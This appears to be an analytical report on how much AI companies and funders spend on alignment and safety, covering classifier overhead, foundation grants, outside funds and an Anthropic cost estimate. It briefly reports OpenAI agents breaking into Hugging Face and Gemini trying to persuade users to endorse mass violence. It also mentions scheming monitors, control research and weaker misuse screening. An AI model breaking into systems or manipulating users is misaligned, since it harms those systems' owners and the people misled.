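Figures for classifiers that look for misuse have another denominator, inference costs. These classifiers are usually small models that check customers' requests and the main model's answers, and block requests such as those for help with a biological weapon. Amodei said in January 2026 that they account for close to 5% of inference costs in some models. That percentage doesn't apply to models without such classifiers, or to the compute that Anthropic uses for training.

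Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on inference, $400 million of it on models with classifiers. If the classifiers account for 5% of that $400 million, they cost $20 million, or 2% of all inference spending. Their share of the company's combined spending on training and inference compute would be even lower.

This $20 million pays to protect a product. One way to tell such spending from research is to ask what the company would have left if it stopped paying. It would keep what it had already learned from an alignment experiment, but if it switched off the classifiers, customers could misuse the model the same day. Designing a better classifier also produces lasting knowledge, but that knowledge is about safeguards, so the work belongs in the middle count.

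Companies have good reason to reduce the compute these checks use, and a fall in the overhead may be good news. For example, a first version might run a large classifier on every answer, using 20% as much compute as the main model's inference. A second version might run a lightweight check on every answer, using 1%, and pass the most suspicious 5% of answers to the large classifier. That adds another 1% (5% of 20%), so the overhead falls from 20% to 2%. If the lightweight check passes on nearly all the dangerous answers, customers are about as safe as before. OpenAI's monitoring already works in stages like this.

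The overhead would also fall if the company became less careful. It could pass only the most suspicious 1% of answers to the large classifier, which would cut the overhead to 1.2%, but more attacks would probably get through. It could also remove the classifiers from some of its models, which would reduce the classifiers' share of the company's total inference. Someone who saw only the percentages could not tell either change from better engineering.

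The overhead can change even when the classifier doesn't. If the main model costs $100 to run for a given number of answers and the classifier costs $5, the overhead is 5%. If engineers then cut the main model's cost to $50, the overhead doubles to 10%, though the company still spends the same amount on protection. A more expensive main model would lower the overhead.

Spending on checking can also rise while overhead falls. A company that cut its overhead from 20% to 5% while the inference it checks grew tenfold would spend two and a half times as much on checking. To judge whether protection has improved, a reader needs to know how much traffic the classifiers check, what share of attacks they catch in tests, and how often they block harmless requests. A company that publishes those three numbers alongside a falling overhead has a good case that its engineering improved.

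## Tracing grants, foundation pledges and venture capital

Funding for alignment research outside the companies is easier to trace than spending on chips in a shared data centre, because charities file tax returns and research funds publish lists of the projects they support. But headline sums are usually far larger than what reaches alignment researchers, because some of the money is for other causes, some still needs approval, and some has been approved but not yet paid out.

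### The OpenAI Foundation

In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", its name for helping society cope with the risks of AI. WTOP's *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* points out that the Foundation gave no time frame. The pledge would come to $5 billion a year over five years, or $1 billion a year over 25. In March 2026 the Foundation promised at least $1 billion for the following year, but this is not simply the first instalment of the $25 billion, because it covers a longer list of causes that includes jobs and community programmes.

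The Foundation can make such promises because it owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report that the Foundation's latest tax filing valued this stake at about $167 billion at the end of 2025. Almost none of this was cash, and the Foundation had started that year with only about $14 million on hand. US private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, which for the OpenAI Foundation would be more than $8 billion. But it isn't classed as a private foundation, so its assets are a poor guide to how much it grants.

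Its past grants were small. In 2024 it gave away about $7.6 million, according to Observer, including $1 million to an AI safety fund and $950,000 to the University of California, Berkeley, for superalignment research. These two grants made up about a quarter of the total. The safety fund also supported work on biological and cyber threats, so only the Berkeley grant, 12.5% of the total, clearly belongs in the narrow count.

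In 2025 the Foundation's total giving rose to about $41 million, more than five times the 2024 figure. But $40.5 million appears to have gone to 208 community non-profits, for purposes such as AI literacy and civic life. That leaves roughly half a million dollars, subject to rounding, for everything else, so the Foundation probably gave less to alignment research than it did in 2024.

The 2026 grants are larger and harder to sort. These are the main ones with published amounts:

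| Announcement in 2026 | Amount | For alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| First life-science grants | $100 million | None |
| Remaining grants from the 2025 community fund | $9.5 million | None |
| AI resilience grants, not yet final when announced | over $130 million | Some, but no amount given |
| Public health datasets | over $125 million | None |
| Second community fund, for 163 non-profits | $50 million | None |

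*Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) describes the dataset grants, and the OpenAI Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* and *Supporting Communities* (2026) describe the community grants. All five add up to about $415 million.

By early December the Foundation had approved $1 billion of grants in eight months and paid out several hundred million, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). So it seems to have kept its promise if approved grants count, although much of the money was still to be paid. About $585 million of the $1 billion doesn't appear in the table. Some of that presumably went to the jobs programme, and some could be for alignment.

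Alignment money is most likely to be in the $130 million for AI resilience. *Resilience in the age of AI*, by Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs that programme, lists its four areas: biological threats, cybersecurity, AI's effect on young people, and "AI model safety", which concerns whether models are truthful, reliable and aligned with human intent. Even the last area is broader than alignment research, since it includes public infrastructure for checking that companies deploy models safely. Zaremba writes that OpenAI's early team thought a good outcome depended primarily on solving alignment, and that the Foundation now considers alignment only one part of the problem.

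He doesn't divide the $130 million among the four areas or name any recipients. On 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's front page still linked to his essay as the latest news on the programme. Without a split, any estimate of alignment funding has to rest on assumptions. If the four areas received equal amounts, model safety would get $32.5 million. If half of that paid for alignment research, alignment would get about $16 million, which is 1.6% of the $1 billion and less than a tenth of a percent of the $25 billion. It would also be 17 times the Berkeley grant, so a small share of the headline figure could still be a large increase for the field. Both assumptions are guesses, and the unexplained $585 million could change the estimate a lot.

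In September the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, the RLHF researcher, to its board, a hint that alignment may get more attention. But he also joined the committee that oversees safety and security at OpenAI, which is different work from choosing grants, so it would be better to wait for a list of recipients before drawing conclusions about funding.

WTOP also quotes Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor, who warns that the tax forms are a poor guide to how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. They are also a poor guide to its alignment spending, because they cover the Foundation's grants, while the company it controls pays its own alignment researchers. The researchers' cost belongs in the company's estimate, and adding it to the Foundation's grants as well would count it twice.

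### Company grants to outside researchers

OpenAI also gives money to outsiders directly. In December 2023, a few months after it set up the Superalignment team, it announced $10 million in "fast grants" for outside research on the same problem, partly funded by Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive. The Berkeley grant of 2024 probably belongs to this programme. If so, adding the $950,000 to the $10 million counts the Berkeley money twice. The programme can't have run entirely through the non-profit in 2024, because the non-profit's total grants that year came to less than $10 million.

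The same problem arises with the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists set up in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The Meridian Institute, a non-profit, managed the fund at first. The $1 million that OpenAI's non-profit gave to a safety fund at Meridian is almost certainly part of this total.

The name of the fund also suggests more alignment research than it has paid for. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects that shared more than $5 million. Four have biological threats or cybersecurity in their titles, and several others test what models can do. Judging by the titles alone, perhaps three could belong in the narrow count:

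- Apollo Research is building monitors for scheming, which means a model covertly pursuing aims of its own.
- The Institute for Decentralized AI is working on oversight for networks of AI agents.
- The University of Toronto is studying how sanctions regulate groups of agents.

The first of these is partly safeguards work. If all the grants were the same size, the three would have received about $1.4 million in total.

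The Alignment Project is much closer to what its name suggests. It started in July 2025 with just over £15 million and had reached £27 million by February 2026. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the new money included £5.6 million ($7.5 million) from OpenAI, which is about a fifth of the £27 million. Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services are also backers, but the announcement doesn't give their amounts.

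If the first 60 projects used all £27 million, they would receive £450,000 each on average. They probably won't use it all, because the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* mentions a second round of grants. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* gives the usual range as £50,000 to £1 million per project.

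Nearly all of this is alignment research by purpose, though some could also help companies build better models. A Stanford project is developing a way to train models whose results are easier to predict. Its researchers hope this will let people steer training away from misaligned solutions. They will also test whether a related change makes training faster and improves performance. The grant counts in full under the purpose test as long as the researchers' main question is still about steering.

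OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution equals about two hours of its spending, based on reported 2025 costs of $34 billion, or about $3.9 million an hour. But it is a lot of money for mathematicians and economists who need little compute, enough to pay for about 12 projects at £450,000 each.

Fellowships are harder to value because companies pay for them partly in kind. The OpenAI Safety Fellowship runs from September 2026 to February 2027 and gives outside researchers a monthly stipend, help with compute, and credits for using OpenAI's models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* (2026). If it took 20 fellows at $20,000 a month each, the programme would cost just under $2 million. Counting credits at list price can inflate such a figure, because $1 million of credits might cost OpenAI only $400,000 to honour. The fellowship's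 topics also include privacy, ethics and misuse, so only some of the fellows would belong in the narrow count.

Anthropic has its own fellowship and is a donor to both of the funds above. To calculate its support for outsiders, an analyst would need its share of each fund, the number of fellows and the average cost per fellow.

### Large sums for other purposes

Some of the biggest commitments AI companies make in the name of responsibility are for things other than alignment research. OpenAI's Daybreak programme includes a $1 billion commitment to cyber defenders, who protect computer systems from attack. This may do a lot of good, especially as models get better at hacking, but it doesn't make any model better aligned. It also falls outside the wide count, which includes security spending only when it protects the AI company's own models and systems.

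All three counts also exclude Anthropic's $200 million for studying AI's economic and social effects. Chalfant (2026) reports in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that OpenAI gave $1 million to 14 projects on similar questions, with recipients including the Tax Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute. The counts exclude that money too. Adding Daybreak and Anthropic's $200 million to a tally of outside alignment funding would increase it by $1.2 billion, about 33 times the whole Alignment Project.

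A useful check is whether any recipient would spend an additional dollar on studying why models depart from what people intend. If none would, the money isn't alignment funding. A hospital's security team, for example, would spend it on fixing its software, and an economist would spend it on surveying employers.

### Philanthropic and government money

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is one of the largest philanthropic funders of AI safety. Its grantees include Redwood Research, a non-profit that helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient.

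At the exchange rate OpenAI used for its own grant, the Alignment Project's £27 million is also about $36 million. So one philanthropic grant to one organisation is as large as a fund that several governments, companies and charities built together for 60 projects. At the middle estimate of cost per researcher from the section on headcounts, which includes equity and compute, $36 million would pay for about 13 company researchers for a year. At the low estimate, it would pay for about 55. Non-profits' costs are usually nearer the low estimate because they have no shares to give staff.

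Neither sum is a yearly figure. If Redwood spends its grant over three years, it will spend $12 million a year on average. Some of the grant may also fall outside the narrow count, because Redwood is best known for its work on control (limiting the harm a model could do even if it were misaligned). Most of that work is safeguards research under the definitions used here. To estimate Coefficient's yearly spending on alignment, one would add up its payments for that year, including instalments on older grants, and then sort the projects by purpose.

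The British government provided only part of the Alignment Project's £27 million. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, and some of the rest came from other companies and charities. That leaves less than £21.4 million from all the public funders together, which include bodies in Canada and Australia. But the total excludes what the UK's AI Security Institute spends on its own staff and on testing models. Much of that testing measures dangerous capabilities, so it belongs in the middle count.

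Competition for the Alignment Project's grants suggests that the field could use more money. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60, or about 7% of the total. Some of the rejected applications were surely weak, so the numbers don't show how much good research went without funding.

Smaller grants can also matter. Founders Pledge, which advises donors, describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a safety research group. FAR.AI had found that Google's Gemini would try to persuade users to endorse mass violence, even though it refused to do so when asked directly. Google then reduced this behaviour considerably. The grant funds more tests of this kind for the EU's AI Office.

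Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. Stan stresses that this is a projection and depends on both Anthropic and OpenAI selling shares to the public. Anthropic has now done so, but OpenAI has postponed its sale. The $40 billion would also be spread across all the causes donors choose. If 1% of it went to alignment research, that would be $400 million a year, or 11 times the Alignment Project's total, but there is no good evidence yet for 1% or any other share.

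Many of these donors may prefer to fund politics. In *The Flood*, Anton Leicht expects AI company employees who care about safety to put a lot of money into American policy and elections, and worries that only a handful of advocacy organisations could use it. Campaign spending may affect which rules companies must follow, and some donors consider this the best way to reduce risk. Such spending isn't alignment research, even if donors and recipients both call it AI safety.

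### Safe Superintelligence and other start-ups

If capital raised counted as spending, Safe Superintelligence, a small company, would far exceed every other funding source in this section except the OpenAI Foundation's pledge. It raised $1 billion within four months of its launch in June 2024. Nvidia later invested another $5 billion, bringing the total to a reported $8 billion, according to Singh, who cites The Economist. That total is more than 200 times the size of the Alignment Project. The company's reported $32 billion valuation is the price investors put on the whole company, not money it can spend on research.

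The capital a start-up raises can far exceed what it spends on alignment each year. Suppose a start-up raises $8 billion and spends $1.5 billion of it in its first two years: $1.2 billion to train more capable models, $200 million on alignment experiments, and $100 million on everything else. It has spent an average of $100 million a year on alignment and still has $6.5 billion in the bank. An analyst who counted the capital raised as one year's alignment spending would be too high by a factor of 80.

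Safe Superintelligence could object that everything it does is for safety, because it exists only to build safe superintelligence. It has a stronger case than Anthropic or OpenAI, since its only product is still in development and it has no customers yet for whom it would train models anyway. If it trains some models purely for research and never sells them, the cost of those runs could count in full.

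But Safe Superintelligence plans to have a product, and investors who value the company at $32 billion presumably expect it to make money. A training run that makes the model more capable is a step towards that product, even if the company does its safety work first. The OECD's advice to classify projects instead of departments is useful here, because a company with one goal can still have projects with different purposes.

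For its alignment spending to be counted, Safe Superintelligence would have to publish what it spent in a given year, how much of that went to alignment projects, and how it decided which projects qualified. It would also have to disclose what became of the models it trained, since a research model can later become the product. Outsiders would need to see enough of the research to judge whether the projects were classified correctly, which may be hardest for a company that wants to keep its methods secret. Until then, its alignment spending is best listed as "unknown", with the $8 billion in a note.

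The same goes for similar start-ups. The Economist counted 29 new AI laboratories that had raised a combined $23 billion in two years, and only slightly more than half had published any code. Thinking Machines Lab, which raised $2 billion, wants AI to extend human will and judgement, which sounds much like alignment, but it also sells a platform for customising models. Conjecture calls itself an alignment company and has worked on systems with deliberately limited capabilities and reasoning that people can follow. More of its budget probably belongs in the narrow count, but it would need to publish the same information to show this.

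### Depending on the companies

Researchers who will need more funding from OpenAI have a reason to avoid embarrassing the company. Even without pressure from OpenAI, they may choose less contentious topics or soften their conclusions, and outsiders wouldn't notice the papers they decided not to write.

Money from philanthropists only partly solves this. Redwood could investigate OpenAI with a grant from Coefficient, which is clearly better than using a grant from OpenAI. But Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' value, because the next wave of donations will come from people who own their shares. A scandal that halved the share price could then also halve the budget of the people investigating it. This seems right about future grants, but less so about money donors have already turned into cash. The OpenAI Foundation is the extreme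 case, since nearly all its wealth is in the company it controls.

The argument for taking the money is that the research may not happen without it. OpenAI argues that the field needs people working on ideas that don't fit any company's plans, in case today's main methods stop working. Companies have little commercial reason to do such work themselves. If researchers turned the grant down, OpenAI would keep $7.5 million, a small sum for the company, and the Alignment Project would have about a fifth less to give.

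The dependence also matters more for some kinds of research than others. Mathematicians can check a proof in learning theory regardless of who paid for it. An assessment of whether OpenAI's newest model deceives its users is much more vulnerable to a funder's influence, because the result could cost the donor money and few outsiders can repeat the work. It would be reasonable to accept company money for the proof but want another funder for the assessment.

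A fund's design can limit its donors' influence over grants. OpenAI says its grant to the Alignment Project has no influence on which projects receive money, and the other backers could keep the fund going if OpenAI left. By contrast, the AI Safety Fund is now closer to its donors. The Frontier Model Forum took over direct management after the Meridian Institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum's founding members are the four companies that gave to the fund, so the donors' own industry body now runs it. This removes a layer of separation between the donors and the choice of projects, though it doesn't prove that the fund chooses badly.

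Control over publication matters at least as much as control over money. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms under which Apollo Research is assessing OpenAI's models. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

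## Adding up an estimate for one company

An outsider can roughly estimate what one company spends by combining staff counts, compute shares and company accounts. The estimate here is for Anthropic, whose prospectus gives the most detail, and covers the first half of 2026. It only illustrates the method, because its most important input, safety's share of research compute, is a guess.

### The formula

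The estimate has four terms:

> safety staff × cost per head
> + research compute × safety share
> + inference compute × safeguard overhead
> + outside grants

Cost per head means pay, benefits and stock, but not the compute that researchers use, which belongs in the second term. The safety share is the fraction of training and research compute that goes to safety work. The safeguard overhead is the fraction of the cost of serving users that goes to misuse classifiers. Every term has to cover the same period, so a half-year estimate uses half of a yearly cost per head.

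In the table, a reported input comes from the company, an inferred one comes from calculation or public evidence, and an assumed one is a guess.

| Input | Low case | High case | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety staff | 119 | 357 | Inferred from public profiles; the tripling is assumed |
| Cost per head, per year | $1 million | $1 million | Assumed |
| Research compute | $5.93 billion | $5.93 billion | Inferred from the filing |
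| Safety share | 1% | 10% | Assumed |
| Inference compute for users | Not used | $3.02 billion | Partly reported, partly inferred |
| Safeguard overhead | Not used | 5% | Assumed |
| Outside grants | No figure | No figure | Unknown |
| Operating expenses | $16.98 billion | $16.98 billion | Inferred from revenue and operating loss |

The $3.02 billion is the cost of serving customers plus Tom's Hardware's upper estimate for free access. The 5% overhead is close to what Amodei reported for some models, but applying it to all inference probably makes the high case too high.

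| Term | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, for half a year | $59.5 million | $178.5 million |
| Research compute | $59.3 million | $593 million |
| Safeguards on inference | Not counted | $151 million |
| Total | about $119 million | about $923 million |
| Share of operating expenses | 0.7% | 5.4% |

Before the prospectus gave a split, a natural guess would have been that half of the $8.95 billion compute bill went to research. That guess gives $105 million ($60 million plus $45 million) in the low case, or 0.6% of operating expenses, and about $850 million in the high case, or 5.0%. Using the prospectus's split instead raised the low estimate by only 14% and the high estimate by only 9%.

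Neither total includes grants, because the size of Anthropic's contributions to outside funds is unknown. If Anthropic had given $7.5 million, as OpenAI did to the Alignment Project, the low total would rise by 6% and the high total by less than 1%.

### Checking the cost per head

Anthropic's accounts allow a check on the assumed $1 million. Teknofilo's *Anthropic gasta más de 95.000 € al mes por empleado* puts the company's personnel expense for the first nine months of 2026 at $4.863 billion. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* (2026) puts the third quarter at $1.711 billion, which leaves $3.152 billion for the first half. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic IPO Puts $26.8 Billion In Unrecognised Employee Stock Costs In Focus* reports that about $2.2 billion of the first-half expense was stock. That leaves roughly $950 million for salaries, bonuses, benefits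 and payroll taxes.

The number of employees is less certain. Anthropic had about 5,300 at the end of September, but it was growing quickly and probably averaged around 3,500 in the first half of the year. Dividing by 3,500 gives a yearly cost per employee of about $1.8 million including stock, or $540,000 without it. Dividing by 5,300 would give $1.2 million including stock.

The figure without stock looks reasonable. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Annual Revenue Reportedly Reaches $4 Billion* cites 2025 visa filings showing salaries of $300,000 to $690,000 for 14 Anthropic employees. The figure with stock is probably too low, because Anthropic had not yet recorded the cost of its restricted stock units.

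The assumed $1 million a head therefore falls between two defensible figures. At $1.8 million, the low case would rise to $166 million (1.0% of operating expenses) and the high case to $1.07 billion (6.3%). Excluding stock from the cost per head but not from operating expenses would make the share too low.

### Which input matters most

The next table starts from the low case and changes one input at a time.

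| Change to the low case | New total | Share of operating expenses |
|---|---|---|
| None | $119 million | 0.7% |
| Half of compute is research, instead of 66% | $104 million | 0.6% |
| Add $7.5 million of grants | $126 million | 0.7% |
| Cost per head of $1.8 million | $166 million | 1.0% |
| Three times the staff | $238 million | 1.4% |
| Add a 5% safeguard overhead | $270 million | 1.6% |
| Safety share of 10% | $653 million | 3.8% |

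The safety share of research compute affects the estimate far more than any other input. Each percentage point costs $59.3 million, almost exactly what 119 people cost for half a year at the assumed rate. Learning whether the share is 3% or 4% would therefore improve the estimate about as much as learning whether Glass.ai had missed half of Anthropic's safety staff.

The best evidence on this input is Anthropic's own estimate that safety work used 6% of its research and development compute in a week of July. Using 6% with the low case's staff and no safeguard overhead gives $415 million, or 2.4% of operating expenses. This estimate is probably better than either end of the range, but it relies on a single week, which fell after the period ended, and on Anthropic's view of what counts as safety.

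### Which count each result belongs to

The low and high cases differ partly because they measure different things. The low case is closest to the narrow count, which covers only alignment research, and the high case is closest to the middle count, which adds capability tests and safeguards. The range of 0.7% to 5.4% is therefore wider than the uncertainty about either count alone.

Even the narrow count could come out below the low case. If only 40 of Glass.ai's 119 people did alignment research, the staff term would fall to $20 million and the total to $79 million, or 0.5% of operating expenses. Alignment research could also use less than 1% of research compute.

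Removing the classifiers from the high case leaves $772 million. That would be a narrow count only if all 357 people and the full 10% of compute went to alignment research, which is unlikely because dangerous-capability tests and developing new safeguards would take some of both.

The wide count also includes security and routine post-training, but Anthropic doesn't publish its spending on either. Suppose security employed another 300 people, at a cost of $150 million for the half-year, and routine post-training used a fifth of research compute, or $1.19 billion. The high case would then rise to about $2.26 billion, or 13% of operating expenses. If post-training used half of research compute, the total would be about $4.04 billion, or 24%. Almost all of the increase comes from post-training, so a claim that a company spends a fifth of its budget on safety is hard to interpret without knowing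 whether it includes post-training. These totals may be slightly too high because some post-training runs are safety experiments, which the 10% safety share already covers.

### Errors to check for

Four mistakes are easy to make with this formula: counting the same compute twice, combining figures from different dates, using another company's share, and treating pledges as spending.

Double counting often comes from using a cost per head that already includes compute. The middle estimate of $2.85 million per researcher, from the section on counting staff, includes $1.25 million of compute. Using that figure here would add $74 million of compute to the low case, on top of the $59 million already in the second term.

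An analyst could also count the work Claude does inside Anthropic twice. Rai's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* reports that the company uses Claude to automate evaluations and safety audits, but the $5.93 billion for research compute already includes this use. The company's filing also values all internal use at the prices customers pay, which are much higher than Anthropic's costs. The company spends about 15 cents on serving customers for each dollar of revenue, so if internal use costs about the same to run, safety audits valued at $10 million would cost around $1.5 million.

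The date of each figure matters because Anthropic is growing so fast. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold each year, so a six-month-old figure would be half the current one. Dividing the high case by Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses, which Reuters put at $12.65 billion, would give 7.3% instead of 5.4%.

Even a percentage can go out of date. Rai reports that the value of Anthropic's internal use of Claude rose more than 250-fold between January and September. If much of that growth was in writing code, safety's share of research compute in February may have differed from July's 6%, even if safety researchers used the same amount of compute in both months.

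When a company's own share is missing, another company's share is not a sound substitute. For example, the 1–2% of compute that OpenAI's Superalignment team reportedly received does not justify the low case's 1%. It was one team's share of OpenAI's total compute in 2023 and 2024, and it is no evidence of what Anthropic gave all its safety researchers in 2026.

Companies also divide their spending differently. Epoch AI has broken down the 2025 expenses of Anthropic and two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, though the Chinese figures cover only part of the year. Research and development compute made up 42% of Anthropic's expenses, 45% of MiniMax's and 59% of Z.ai's. If each company gave 10% of that compute to safety, safety compute would be 4.2% of Anthropic's expenses and 5.9% of Z.ai's. Applying Z.ai's 5.9% to Anthropic would overestimate Anthropic's safety compute by 40%.

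Epoch's breakdown also shows that early figures can be unreliable. Epoch estimated Anthropic's total expenses for 2025 at $9.7 billion, based on press reports of the company's projections, and called the estimate somewhat speculative. The prospectus later showed operating expenses about 30% higher. An analyst who had used the earlier total would have overstated safety's share of expenses by about 30%.

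Pledges could distort the estimate more than any of these. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* reports a TechCrunch estimate that combines about $80 billion of shares in Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund, $23 billion of shares pledged by employees, and $53 billion that the company might give to match them. The total is about nine times Anthropic's operating expenses for the half-year. Nearly all of it is shares whose value will change, and the employees will choose which causes receive their donations. TechCrunch's interviews suggest that AI safety research will be among those causes, but the grants term should include a donation only when a research group receives the money.

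According to Sacra's *Anthropic*, an investor research page, the company recorded about $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching donations in the third quarter. Adding these charges would more than triple the high case, but they fall outside the first half, and no source gives the amount that will go to alignment research.

### Why the estimate doesn't carry over to Google or Meta

The formula would work for Google or Meta, but it would need new inputs. Glass.ai published only a combined figure for Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, and its count didn't cover Meta. Scaling Anthropic's result to another company's workforce would assume that both have the same proportion of safety staff, which is part of what the estimate is meant to measure.

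Compute is even harder to estimate. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google DeepMind had the computing capacity of 1 million to 2.5 million Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because Epoch can't tell how Google divides its chips between its AI laboratory, customers who rent them, and other AI applications. It has the same problem with Meta. Even if we knew exactly what share of its compute Google DeepMind gives to safety, the high estimate of the amount would be 2.5 times the low one.

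The estimate also depends on how an analyst prices the chips. Anthropic rents most of its compute, so its expenses show roughly what it pays suppliers. Google designs many of its own chips and runs them in its own data centres, so an analyst could value an hour of chip time at what it costs Google to provide or at what a customer would pay to rent it, which would probably be higher. Comparing Anthropic's rent with Google's internal cost could make Anthropic appear to spend more on safety than Google, even if both gave their safety researchers the same number of chips.

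The safeguard term has a similar problem, even for OpenAI. Cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic counts all the revenue from these sales as its own and pays for the compute, while OpenAI accounts for them differently. A 5% overhead would therefore apply to a different set of costs at each company. Google sells its models through its own cloud business, so an analyst would have to decide which of that business's costs to include before applying a percentage.

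## Testing field totals and ratios

An estimate for one company doesn't apply to the others, so public debate mostly relies on totals for the whole field and on ratios of capabilities to safety spending. The best-known of these figures leave out most or all of what AI companies themselves spend on safety.

### The 10,000-to-1 ratio

Some people say Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who co-wrote a standard textbook on AI, claimed that the world spends 10,000 times as much on making AI more capable as on making it safe. The attribution is unverified and his documented comparisons are different, so it would be unwise to quote the number as his.

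FedScoop reports that at a Senate hearing in July 2023, Russell cited figures showing roughly $10 billion a month going into start-ups that aimed to build AGI. He called this about ten times the size of the National Science Foundation, which funds American research in physics, chemistry, biology and other fields, and asked how to direct that flow of resources toward safety. His comparison did not include safety spending. In *AI*, a talk to other researchers, Russell (2024) asked for safety companies that would "operate on a scale comparable to the unsafe AI companies", but he gave no ratio there either. Hindustan Times' *AI pioneer Stuart Russell warns of $3 trillion AI bubble* reports his estimate that AI investment is 50 times greater than the Manhattan Project, which also does not measure safety spending.

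Figures from that period can still be used to get a ratio of roughly 10,000 to 1. Private investment of $10 billion a month in the companies is $120 billion a year. The NSF planned to spend $10 million a year on AI safety research in 2023 and 2024, according to Stephen McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (last updated in January 2025). Dividing the first annual figure by the second gives 12,000 to 1. This is only a reconstruction, but anyone who calculated the ratio this way would be comparing all private investment in the companies with a single public research programme.

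The ratio falls quickly as other safety money goes in. The table keeps the capabilities side at $100 billion.

| Safety spending included | Total | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| The NSF programme | $10 million | 10,000 to 1 |
| Plus $100 million from philanthropists | $110 million | about 900 to 1 |
| Plus $32 million inside companies, an estimate from old staff counts | $142 million | about 700 to 1 |
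| The same, but with $1 billion inside companies | $1.11 billion | 90 to 1 |

The last row is hypothetical, but it shows how much the result depends on the companies' own spending. The philanthropic and NSF amounts also overlap slightly, because Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, supplied $5 million of the NSF's $20 million. The $100 billion is also a problem because it is money that investors put into companies, which may spend it over several years and on sales and customer service as well as research.

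### The 250-to-1 ratio

The claim that the world invests $250 in making AI more capable for every $1 in making it safe comes from *Navigating Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Barnes, 2024), a Founders Pledge guide for philanthropists. Barnes explained the calculation in *Tom Barnes on How to Build a Resilient World*, an episode of the Future of Life Institute Podcast: in 2023, philanthropists spent about $100 million on safety, while companies and investors put something like $25 billion into building generative AI.

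The host asked whether the ratio would hold if the companies' own safety work were included. Barnes replied that it wasn't clear how much they spent, and that even the line between safety and capabilities was controversial. He guessed that the companies' own ratio was perhaps 100 to 1. If that applied to the whole $25 billion, the companies would have spent about $250 million on safety, two and a half times as much as the philanthropists. Total safety spending would then be about $350 million, and the headline ratio would fall to about 71 to 1.

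His guess about staff is hard to reconcile with the 100 to 1 ratio. He thought that 10 to 20% of staff might work on safety at companies such as Google DeepMind, though far fewer at OpenAI, and that many other companies had no team for the most serious risks. At 10%, a company has only nine other employees for each one working on safety. Both guesses could be right if the companies without such teams spend a great deal. But he was speaking off the cuff, and Glass.ai's later count of 3.4% across four companies suggests that 10 to 20% was too high.

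Leaving out company money can make sense for a donor. Barnes argues that companies will fund methods with a commercial use, such as RLHF, but neglect more theoretical questions, such as whether very capable systems tend to seek power. A donor deciding whether to fund that theory needs to know how much money is available for it, and $250 million of company spending on other topics wouldn't help much. The ratio is misleading when someone quotes it as if it covered all safety spending worldwide.

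### What the field totals include

McAleese attempts a more detailed total in his overview. He counts research meant to reduce risks from advanced AI, and leaves out work on privacy, fairness, disinformation and jobs. His main chart adds up grants from large funders and excludes company spending. In 2023 the three largest active funds he describes together gave about $80 million: $46 million from Open Philanthropy, $30 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $4.3 million from the Long-Term Future Fund. He also cites earlier estimates of about $9 million for the field in 2017 and about $40 million in 2019 for spending by effective altruists, who try to find the most effective ways to do good and were early funders of AI safety.

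McAleese estimates company spending separately, by asking what it would cost to run each company's safety team as a non-profit:

1. Guess the number of people on the team. He uses 5 to 20 each for DeepMind and OpenAI, 10 to 40 for Anthropic, and 5 to 15 for Conjecture.
2. Estimate the typical salary.
3. Roughly double it to cover taxes, benefits, offices and compute.

The estimate for the four companies together is $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. McAleese calls this conservative because companies such as OpenAI probably spend much more on compute than the non-profits he used to set the multiplier.

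The staff numbers are now badly out of date. He puts Anthropic's total staff at 164, but it had 5,300 employees by September 2026. At his $600,000 per person, the 119 safety staff that Glass.ai found at Anthropic would cost $71 million, more than twice his $32 million total for all four companies. All 373 people in Glass.ai's count would cost $224 million. At the middle estimate of $2.85 million per researcher from the section on counting staff, which includes equity and far more compute, they would cost about $1.06 billion. The increase from $32 million to $1.06 billion isn't a growth rate, because much of it comes from changing the method. Glass.ai also counted a slightly different set of companies and used a broader definition of safety.

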